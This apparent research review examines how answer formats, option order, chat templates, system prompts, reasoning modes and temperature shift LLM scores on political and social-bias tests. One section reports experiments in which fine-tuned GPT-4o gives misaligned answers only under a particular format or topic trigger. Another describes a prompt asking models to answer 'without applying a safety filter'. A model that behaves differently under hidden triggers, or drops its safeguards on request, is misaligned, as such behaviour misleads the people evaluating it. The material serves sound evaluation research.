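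GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in the written one, and Mistral did the same on 23. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall shift as right-leaning and libertarian, but the rightward part rests on very few answers. Their percentages work out to a rightward move on 4 of the 6 economic statements where GPT-3.5 changed its answer, and 7 of 10 for Mistral. The libertarian part is stronger, at 11 of 13 social statements for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so a general tendency to disagree more in writing could account for much of the shift.

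Later studies confirmed that the format matters but did not confirm the direction of the shift. Wright and colleagues found that closed and open answers gave different results. In an English-only experiment, Debevc and colleagues let each model write an answer first and then asked it which option matched. The scores averaged 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than with the direct method. However, the experiment had only 12 matching prompts per model, and the uncertainty ranges for the shifts included zero.

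Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the kinds of request that users really make, and several groups have since tried to do so. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found that the results still depend on how researchers build the prompts. One set of prompts came from templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with the topic and stance filled in. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set, using real prompts as examples. Annotators compared real, templated and Claude-written prompts side by side and found the templated ones the least believable. The two sets gave systematically different estimates of a model's political stance, even when the topic and the user's stance were the same. The difference was clearest when the user was meant to be neutral. In that case, the templates overstated the model's lean in the direction of the inserted phrase, so some of the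 measured stance came from the researcher's wording.

### Option order and option labels

A model answering a multiple-choice question may favour an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its letter or number (label bias). In an ordinary list, "A" is also the first option, so researchers can separate the two biases only by varying the labels independently of the positions.

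*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this evidence. In a 2024 experiment that moved the letters around, bias toward particular letters was stronger than bias toward particular positions. Another study found a preference for "A" in 43 models, even when the options were in random order. Other researchers have reported a preference for the last option, so the direction of the bias is still in dispute. *GYROval* also cites a study in which reordering the options lowered performance by between 13% and 75%.

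The effect on survey answers can be large too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of the questions it gave to Phi-3-mini, a model with under 4 billion parameters. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards the later options. According to *RBCorr* (2026), the bias also depends on the kind of question. It was fairly mild on questions with four options and strong on a reasoning task with three, where Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally spread their choices more evenly.

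On the PCT, this kind of bias can look like a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", gives a score of about (0.0, +4.36). This follows from how the test is built. Agreement counts towards one end of the social axis on 31 of the 43 social statements and towards the other end on 12. When every answer is the same, the 12 cancel out 12 of the 31, which leaves 19. Each "strongly disagree" lies half an item's range from the middle, or about 0.235 points, so the 19 statements add up to about 4.5 points. The 18 economic statements split nine and nine, so constant answers cancel out on that axis.

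Debevc and colleagues remove the bias by showing the options in four arrangements. The last three columns of this table give the answer that each habit produces:

| Arrangement | Options, top to bottom | Always the top option | Always "A" | Always "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A strongly disagree, B disagree, C agree, D strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree | agree |
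| Answers reversed | A strongly agree, B agree, C disagree, D strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree | agree |
| Keys reversed | D strongly disagree, C disagree, B agree, A strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree | agree |
| Both reversed | D strongly agree, C agree, B disagree, A strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree | agree |

Across the four arrangements, a model that always takes the top option chooses "strongly disagree" twice and "strongly agree" twice, which averages out to the middle of the scale. So does a model that always answers "A". The first two arrangements alone would cancel the effect of either habit on the average, but "A" is at the top in both, so a researcher couldn't tell which habit the model had. With all four, the two habits produce different patterns of answers.

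The bias cancels only in the average over a block of 300 questionnaires, in which each arrangement appeared about 75 times. Any single questionnaire still contains the full bias.

Averaging also pulls real positions towards the centre. Suppose a model would score -5 on the economic axis if it always responded to the statements, but it does so only 40% of the time and otherwise picks the top option. Those top-option picks average to 0 across the four arrangements, so its average score is 0.4 × (-5) + 0.6 × 0 = -2. Averaging removes the false lean but makes the model look more moderate than its responses to the statements are.

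For commercial models that return only text, *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does letting it reason before it answers.

### Habits of agreeing and disagreeing

The last column of the table is the same in every row. If a model tends to agree with whatever it reads, reordering the options has no effect, because the tendency depends on the meaning of the answer.

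Models often lean towards "yes" or "no", and the direction differs between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", whatever the right answer is. *RBCorr* found a moderate lean towards "no" in all the models it covered. The base version of OLMo, an open model that Haller and colleagues tested, answered "no" all 1,222 times. So researchers can't assume that models share the human tendency to say yes to survey questions.

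*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) shows how wording and answer format can affect a political result. Sixty-six models answered 75 questions from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and Barmettler also asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. The left-wing lean seen on questionnaires did not carry over to the referendums, where models were closest to centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Barmettler reads this as a dislike of change, but a habit of saying no would produce the same votes. Rewording the proposals so that "yes" keeps things as they are would distinguish the two explanations.

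Wording can also increase agreement. In one optional introduction, Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this introduction moved the social score towards authoritarian in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On a scale from 0 to 3, agreement that some races are superior rose by 1.32 on average, and agreement with a statement about astrology rose by 1.20.

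That result is hard to reconcile with the direction of the +4.36. More agreement made the models look authoritarian here, yet by the same paper's calculation, constant disagreement does too. The answers that changed in Röttger and colleagues' written test also conflict with that calculation, since disagreeing mostly counted as libertarian. The size of the first-option bias is well supported, but its sign should be checked, which anyone can do by clicking "strongly disagree" 62 times on the PCT website.

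The usual remedy is to include statements that point in opposite directions. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a politically reversed version of every statement. For the left-wing statements and the right-wing statements separately, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, and then combine the two results:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}, \qquad B = P_{\text{agree}} - P_{\text{disagree}}$$

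A model that agrees with everything has $B = 1$ on both sides and a bias of 0. A model that agrees with every right-wing statement and rejects every left-wing one has a bias of (1 - (-1)) / 2 = 1. One article that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had already found signs of the problem. When its researchers reworded the PCT, using negation in some versions, GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on the negated test than on the original.

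As with the four arrangements, though, a model that ignores the statements also scores 0.

### Stereotype tests

Social bias benchmarks have the same weakness, even though many of their questions have correct answers. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 2,016 gender questions from BBQ to 12 open-weight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They used nine prompt formats with the same meaning. One had no task instruction, and the other eight paired each of four instructions with uppercase or lowercase answer letters. They rotated the order of the options to reduce position bias.

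For texts that contained the answer, the bias score was the accuracy on texts that fit the stereotype minus the accuracy on texts that contradict it, on a scale from -100 to 100. The gap between a model's highest and lowest score across the nine formats ranged from 12.7 points for Llama 2 7B to 34.1 for Llama 2 13B. The models' ranking also changed with the format.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt usually helped. It cut the gap for Llama 2 13B to 7.5 points but widened it to 16.7 points for Llama 2 7B.

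Half of these models scored about as well as guessing. With three options, guessing gives about 33% correct, and the Falcon and OPT models got between 32% and 35% even when the prompt included solved examples and the text contained the answer. A bias score for such a model is mostly noise, much like the smallest Gemma's coordinates on the PCT. The problem isn't limited to models that guess, because the chat version of Llama 2 13B got about 55% right and its bias score still moved by 14.3 points between formats when the prompts had no solved examples.

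*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 360 BBQ questions rewritten as multiple-choice questions, agreement scales with 2 to 10 points, and open questions. Mistral was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. This reversal was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking the model to explain its reasoning.

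The formats allow different ways of avoiding a stereotype. In multiple choice, the models often picked a person even when the text didn't say who had done what. On the agreement scales, they often strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, and these answers cancelled out in the average, which hid a lot of stereotyping. In free text, they could decline to name anyone, and the model that labelled the answers put refusals, vague replies and irrelevant text all under "unknown". The low free-text scores may therefore reflect more caution, the broad "unknown" label, or both.

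The same researchers compared the models' answers to 158 survey questions about gender with Americans' answers. Mistral was the closest to the human answers in multiple choice and free text and the furthest on the agreement scales, while Gemma showed the reverse. Part of this comes from how the researchers built a distribution from the scales. They averaged the ratings for each option separately, although a person answering the original question could choose only one.

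### Why Moore and colleagues found models consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. They gave these to several Llama models, GPT-4o and a few others, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Large models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, formats and languages, and at least as consistent as a comparison group of 165 people. On related questions about the same topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for the people and 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

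Röttger and colleagues counted a statement as contradictory if even one of ten wordings produced the opposite answer. Under this strict rule, about 40% of statements would show a contradiction if each wording had an independent 5% chance of producing the opposite answer. The observed rates were 23% for Mistral and 37% for GPT-3.5, so any two wordings of a statement may usually have produced the same answer. The contradictions were concentrated on some statements, and on others the models gave the same answer every time.

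Moore and colleagues compared the answer probabilities with a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the answers, it is

$$D_{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$ adds up, over the answers $c$, how far $P$ departs from the average $M$. They find the distribution that lies closest to all the wordings and report the average distance from it. With two possible answers, the score can't go above about 0.46, a ceiling that matches the square root of the formula. On that basis, two wordings give these scores:

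| Probability of "yes", wording 1 | Wording 2 | Does the top answer flip? | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | yes | 0.46 |
| 95% | 55% | no | 0.18 |
| 60% | 40% | yes | 0.07 |

The first and last rows each count as a flip, and the middle row does not. Measured by divergence, the last row is almost consistent. Both measures are defensible, but if a questionnaire is scored from the model's top answers, a flip has its full effect on the score even when the divergence is small.

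The divergence also favours models over people. The researchers had probabilities for the models but only single answers from people, which they entered as 0% or 100%. A person who is nearly undecided and changes their answer between two wordings scores 0.46, while a model that moves from 60% to 40% scores 0.07. The finding that large models match people is therefore weaker than it sounds, though how much weaker depends on how confident the models were.

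Base models were mostly more consistent than their instruction-tuned versions, and about equally consistent on every topic. The same property may help explain this odd result, because a model that gives "yes" and "no" about 50% each, whatever the question, gets a perfect consistency score.

Instruction-tuned models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Across related questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, while for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. Results also varied widely among controversial topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the ceiling, and 0 on women's rights. The PCT has many statements on controversial topics, and some are also vague, so it would produce more flips than Moore and colleagues' questions even if everything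 else were equal.

Moore and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with at least 34 billion parameters. Most of the smaller models they tried favoured certain option positions. Nearly all the striking reversals in the other studies come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, or from GPT-3.5. But wording and option order still had measurable effects on the 27- and 32-billion-parameter models that Debevc and colleagues tested. Newer models also differ a lot in how consistent they are. When Barmettler asked the same political questions in different languages, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98% of the time and a Mistral model 50%.

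## What do chat templates, system prompts and reasoning modes change?

Researchers write the question and order its options themselves, but they usually don't see the text that the chat template adds.

### One question as typed and as received

Suppose a researcher types this:

> Choose one of the following options. "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong." A: strongly disagree. B: disagree. C: agree. D: strongly agree.

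If the researcher sends it to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with the developer's template and no system prompt, the model receives these pieces as one continuous string:

| Piece of the string | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system turn | Template |
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | Template, because the researcher left the system prompt empty |
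| Markers that close the system turn and open the user's turn | Template |
| The question, exactly as typed | Researcher |
| A marker that closes the user's turn | Template |
| A marker that opens the assistant's turn | Template, if the researcher's code asks for it |

Qwen 3 has no default system prompt, so a study that compares the two generations with their own templates also varies whether the prompt contains this sentence.

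Meta's template for Llama 3.1 adds two lines to the system turn even when the researcher writes a system prompt. One gives the date at which the model's knowledge ends, and the other gives today's date, which defaults to 26 July 2024. The Llama 3.2 template can take the date from the computer's clock, so the same script can send slightly different text each day. Whether a date line changes a political score is an open question.

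### How two studies of one model can differ

Studies may differ in whether they use the chat template, and a single study may use it for some models but not others. According to *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the code of an earlier study applied the template to three Qwen models but not to Llama 3.2 3B. On 200 maths questions, adding the template lowered the accuracy of all six models tested. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, gives the higher of the scores with and without the template for each task. This method doesn't work for a political questionnaire, which has no right answers.

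A study can also use a template made for a different model. *CaLLM* (2026) ran Gemma 3 with its own template and with one made for Alpaca, an older model. On one set of eight tasks, Gemma did better with Alpaca's template, averaging 0.31 against 0.21 with its own. On a second set, the averages were almost equal, but only because gains on some kinds of task roughly offset losses on others. Even templates meant for the same model can give different results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tried three on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a much higher measure of how well the model recognises that it is being tested.

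Most model files contain their own chat template, but for some models the inference engine supplies it. *ASCII Attack* (2026) calls this a reproducibility hazard, using Gemma 4 31B in Ollama as its example. Updating the engine could then change the prompt while the model file stays the same.

The last row of the table matters most for researchers who score probabilities instead of written answers. Debevc and colleagues read the logits at the last position of the prompt. If the prompt ends where the user's turn closes, the most probable next token is normally the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the four answer keys share very little probability. Applying softmax to the four keys alone hides the problem. The marker is easy to omit by mistake because the widely used Transformers library leaves it out by default.

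### Bias scores with and without a template

Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, ran most of their bias tests both with and without the developers' templates. They mainly studied how compression affects bias, but their results for the uncompressed models also allow a comparison of the two formats. In one test, they asked the models to agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements and told them to disregard their content policy. In another, they used GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 survey questions with answers from people in many countries.

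| Score, without → with template | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes, greedy decoding | 22% → 0% | 21% → 0% | 10% → 1% |
| Agreement with stereotypes, temperature 1 | 9% → 0% | 34% → 1% | 20% → 2% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, inequality between countries | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.12 |

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, summarise these results as similar bias scores in both formats, with some reductions caused by refusals. That fits the survey row but understates the change in the other two rows, where agreement almost disappeared in all three models. When Kirsten and colleagues wrote that the two formats showed similar trends, they were mainly describing how compression changed the scores. They also noted that models with the template either disagreed with the stereotypes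 or refused to respond, so Mistral's fall in agreement from 34% to 1% may partly reflect refusals.

The template could also make a bias measurable. In a third test, the models had to give a benefit, such as a backstage pass, to a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Without the template, Llama 2 named nobody in 66 of 70 cases, which left too few answers to calculate a bias score. With the template and greedy decoding, it answered often enough, and its score was 1.0, the maximum, which means that it chose the same group every time.

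The survey result offers little reassurance because many of the model's answers could have changed without affecting the score. For each country, Kirsten and colleagues calculated the distance between the model's answers and those of people there, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal these distances were. The coefficient depends only on the distances' proportions. If a model's distances from three countries are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the coefficient is 0.22, and it would still be 0.22 if the template doubled all three.

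Few studies directly test how templates affect political or value surveys, and this comparison is the closest one available. No published study seems to run the PCT or the cultural map on the same models with and without their templates and report both positions. Work on other kinds of preference suggests that the size of a score may be less stable than its direction. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), the Qwen 2.5 template gave two of the instruction-tuned models much larger preference margins, but instruction-tuned models still matched a reference ranking better than base models did.

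### Disclaimers, missing answers and broken text

Röttger and colleagues found that models often failed to give a valid PCT answer because they stressed that they could not have opinions. The chat template may be partly responsible for such disclaimers. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters ten prompts that invited them to talk about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?". Each model, with its weights unchanged, answered every prompt ten times with the chat template and ten times without it. Removing the template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer from 53% to 36% and raised the share describing feelings or experiences from 1% to 15%. The shift went in the same direction in all eight models.

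Maczan also looked for the cause inside three of the models. For each one, he subtracted the average activations when the model was not giving a disclaimer from the average when it was. When Gemma 2 9B ran without a template, adding this difference to its activations raised its disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%, its rate with the template. A random change of the same size had little effect on Gemma and Llama but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, so the result for Qwen is harder to interpret.

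A chat template can make valid answers more common in a task with a fixed answer format, even though templates also make disclaimers more common. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), a study of job screening, the template raised the share of valid answers from 62% to 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29% to 58% for Gemma 2 2B. It didn't make the decisions reliably more stable. When only the presentation of a résumé changed, Llama's decision flipped less often with the template (30% instead of 36%), but Gemma's flipped more often (46% instead of 36%). Political questionnaires combine a fixed format with a request for an opinion, so neither the job-screening result nor the increase in disclaimers is enough to predict how a template will affect them.

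Without a chat template, some models produce degenerate text, meaning text that is repetitive or meaningless. *ASCII Attack* ran Gemma 4 31B on 640 prompts and found one degenerate output with the template and 487 (76%) without it. The rate was much lower in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), which let models write freely without a chat template. There, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen.

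An automatic scorer can mistake broken text for a value. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 115 of the outputs that Gemma 4 produced without its template, and 94 of those were degenerate. A researcher who compared outputs with and without the template by safety score alone would conclude that the template makes a model safer, when it mainly makes the text readable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a similar error that did not involve a missing template. Models trained to answer in single characters or words gave the same kind of answer to safety questions, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

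On a political test, a parser that accepts the first letter from A to D could extract an "answer" from a lot of nonsense. *ASCII Attack* recommends removing degenerate outputs before scoring. Researchers who do this should also count the outputs they remove, because a model with only 15 usable answers out of 62 has not answered enough of the test for its score to be meaningful.

### System prompts and the format of the training data

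A system prompt can change a political score by suggesting who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts. When the prompt said the user was conservative, this lean shrank sharply, and in several cases it reversed. Saying the user was progressive changed almost nothing. When the researchers asked the models which answer the person behind the usual prompt wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Leaving out a description of the user therefore doesn't make the prompt neutral, since a model may respond as if a progressive were asking. This effect differs from the shifts Nguyen and Ahmad caused by changing the system prompt's tone.

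For some fine-tuned models, a formatting instruction alone can change the apparent values. Earlier work had shown that training a model only on code with security flaws can make it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programming answers with hidden security flaws. They then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each at temperature 1.

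Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was flawed code. With a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, like the code it had seen in training, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% flawed code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. Under the same system prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% and 43.3%.

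The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers built these models to have the problem, so the rates don't measure how common it is in released models. The result matters for value tests because many require a strict output format for easier parsing, and a test in one format can miss behavior that another format triggers. People who download a fine-tuned model rarely know what its training data looked like.

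In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small "student" models on harmless instructions, with or without the chat template, then tested every student with the template. Distillation trains a student to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. On one benchmark of harmful requests, Gemma 2 2B complied with 16.0% before distillation, 19.2% after distillation without the template and 51.4% after distillation with it.

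They attribute the damage mainly to the template on the student's side, but their own check supports this only weakly. Gemma complied with 18.3% when only the student's text had the template and 16.9% when only the teacher's did. The large increase occurred only when both had it. A mismatch between the two may simply weaken the teacher's influence.

Another possible reason plain-text training looked safer is that the researchers never tested the students in plain text. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that damage from plain-text training might appear mostly with plain-text prompts. Budathoki and colleagues found that the model's internal representations changed less after plain-text training, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

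### Reasoning modes

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In Qwen 3, the same weights can answer with or without this reasoning, and the chat template sets the mode. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning between two special markers and then answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that with thinking off, the template places an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. A researcher who leaves out the empty block and scores answer keys immediately after the assistant marker may be scoring them where the model would normally start to reason.

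Debevc and colleagues compared the two modes in four Qwen 3 models, as part of their English experiment with written answers. They matched runs by model, persona and prompt configuration, which gave 24 pairs of score clouds (four models times six persona settings).

Thinking made the scores less sensitive to the prompt. They covered a smaller area with thinking in all 24 pairs, and the median area was 0.51 times that without thinking. Most of the reduction was on the social axis, where the median standard deviation fell to 0.56 times its size without thinking, compared with 0.85 on the economic axis. The average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). The average social score moved 0.20 points in the libertarian direction, but the interval included zero and the 8-billion-parameter model moved the other way.

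These differences belong to the whole procedure and can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the recommended settings also differ between the modes:

| Setting | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Top-p | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Maximum new tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 |

The lower temperature would tend to make the written answers more alike and the higher top-p would tend to make them more varied, so the direction of their combined effect is unclear. Debevc and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared thinking with direct scoring of the answer keys. Thinking scores were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian. This comparison again rests on only 12 prompts per model.

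Larger models may change less. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, both with reasoning off (or as low as possible) and with light reasoning. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Theory changed |
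|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

On the "light" setting, Qwen produced 80 times as much reasoning as Claude, so the table can't show which model's judgments are most sensitive to reasoning. Some of the changes are probably random, since even within a single mode, the three verdicts on a scenario disagreed for up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model.

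Across all 100 scenarios, agreement between the models was practically the same with and without reasoning. Madur did find more agreement with reasoning on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without it, with the average number of agreeing pairs rising from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But he had selected those scenarios for their disagreement, and because the answers are partly random, a second run without reasoning would probably also have shown more agreement on them.

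When a model imitates survey respondents, reasoning seems to affect the spread of the answers more than their accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted individual people's answers from their background data, and switching on reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The variance of Gemma 4's answers, however, rose from 0.83 to 0.93 of the human variance. This doesn't conflict with the Qwen experiment, where reasoning reduced the spread between prompts, because the spread here is between simulated people. Reasoning also made each prediction about 3 times slower for Ministral 3, 5 times for Gemma 4 and 21 times for Qwen 3, which limits how many prompt variants a small laboratory can test with reasoning on.

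## Does temperature change the values or only the spread?

The inference engine applies the temperature after the model has computed its logits, so temperature can't change anything inside the model, but it can still change the score. Temperature changes how spread out the answers are, and it also moves the average unless the answer probabilities are balanced around the middle of the scale.

### One question at five temperatures

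Suppose a question has four answers worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, with logits of 0, 1.0, 1.2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 12.4%, 33.8%, 41.3% and 12.4%, and the average score is

$$0 \times 0.124 + 1 \times 0.338 + 2 \times 0.413 + 3 \times 0.124 \approx 1.54$$

The midpoint of the scale is 1.5, so the model barely leans either way. Greedy decoding returns 2 because the third answer has the highest logit.

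If a researcher rewords the question and the second logit rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the average at temperature 1 falls only to 1.48, but the greedy answer changes from 2 to 1.

| Temperature | Average, original wording | Average, new wording | Gap between wordings | Standard deviation, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
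| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.45 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.49 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Raising the temperature doesn't change the most likely answer, but it steadily increases the spread and moves the average towards 1.5, the average score from picking at random. If the logits were 0, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 1.5 at any temperature above 0, and only the spread would change.

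The gap between the wordings matters most for research. A researcher who uses greedy decoding would report that the rewording reversed the model's answer, while one who averages samples at temperature 1 would report almost no effect, and both would be right about the quantity they measured.

The difference can be large on the PCT. If the four answers are evenly spaced, one step on an economic statement moves the score by about 0.37 compass points. If a rewording had this effect on all 18 economic statements in the same direction, the greedy score would move by 6.7 points and the average by 0.4. Real statements won't all be near-ties, but Röttger and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so some of the contradictory answers they counted may come from near-ties where a new wording changed the top answer.

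### Does the Political Compass score depend on decoding settings?

Kamal and colleagues tested this directly on their four 4-bit models. They combined ten wordings of the instruction with two values each of temperature, top-k and the number of beams (the partial answers that beam search keeps). This gave 80 questionnaires per model, each run once.

The table gives p-values for the economic and social scores from one-way analysis of variance, which tests one setting at a time by comparing the differences between its group averages with the variation inside the groups. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

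| Setting | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 3 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Top-k | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Number of beams | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.31 / <0.001 | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.48 / 0.08 |
| Instruction wording | <0.001 / <0.001 | <0.001 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.20 | <0.001 / 0.20 |

Temperature and top-k had no detectable effect on any model, and a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model also showed no temperature effect. Wording affected every model's economic score, but clearly affected the social score only for Gemma.

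The number of beams affected scores more than the paper's text suggests. The text mentions an effect only for Falcon, but the table also shows one for Llama's social score. On the 8 Values test, the text reports no decoding effects, but the paper's figures show strong beam effects on all four of Falcon's scores and one of Mistral's, and a weaker effect on one of Llama's.

The evidence that temperature has no effect is weaker than these p-values suggest, because the paper doesn't give the two temperatures. Comparing 0.6 with 0.7 would be much more likely to miss an effect than comparing 0.1 with 1.5.

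The one-way tests also had little power to detect a small shift. Each temperature group contains all ten wordings, and the test treats the differences between wordings as noise. Suppose raising the temperature moves every score by 0.3 points, the wordings differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With 40 questionnaires per group, a one-way test would typically give a p-value of about 0.2. On the same data, a two-way test that first removes the differences between wordings would give a p-value well below 0.001. Later in the paper, Kamal and colleagues used two-way tests for wording and fine-tuning, but not for wording and temperature.

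They justified the one-way tests by assuming that decoding settings and wordings don't interact. In the worked example they do, because the same rewording moves the score by 1 point at temperature 0 and by 0.06 at temperature 1. If lowering the temperature raises the score for half of the wordings and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average is the same at both temperatures, and a one-way test detects no effect of temperature.

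The tests also compare averages, but temperature changes the spread first. Kamal and colleagues checked whether the groups had equal variances, but only to choose the right version of the test. They ran each combination once, so they couldn't measure how much a model's score varies under identical settings.

Some of the models may also not have been sampling at all. On 8 Values, the test statistics for temperature and top-k are around $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-31}$ for Falcon and Mistral, which is zero apart from rounding error, so the average scores at the two temperatures were identical. Random sampling would be unlikely to produce identical averages on four scores for two models. Common software ignores temperature and top-k when sampling is off but still uses the number of beams, which fits the pattern in the results. For Llama and Gemma, the statistics were small but not zero.

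The study supports the claim that wording affects small models' average scores more than decoding settings do. It provides little evidence about how temperature affects the spread, and it may not have tested temperature at all for two of the four models.

### Uncertainty that moves from one place to another

Debevc and colleagues had the logits of the answer keys, so they could calculate the scores at any temperature without running the models again. They did this for temperatures from 0 to 2 on their four largest models, which have 12 to 32 billion parameters. They left out the smaller models, whose scores stay near the centre at any temperature.

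They call the differences between personas the signal and measure it as the standard deviation of the personas' average coordinates. The signal fell steadily as the temperature rose, on both axes and in all four models. As in the worked example, a high temperature pulls the Marxist's and the free-marketeer's scores towards the centre, so a moderate score at temperature 2 may come from the temperature alone.

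Total volatility, which combines response entropy and prompt sensitivity, stayed roughly flat. Lowering the temperature reduced the first and increased the second. A yes/no question shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher uses two wordings equally often, and at temperature 1 the model says "yes" 60% of the time with one and 40% with the other. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 gives these variances:

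| Temperature | Chance of "yes", by wording | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 69% / 31% | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 60% / 40% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
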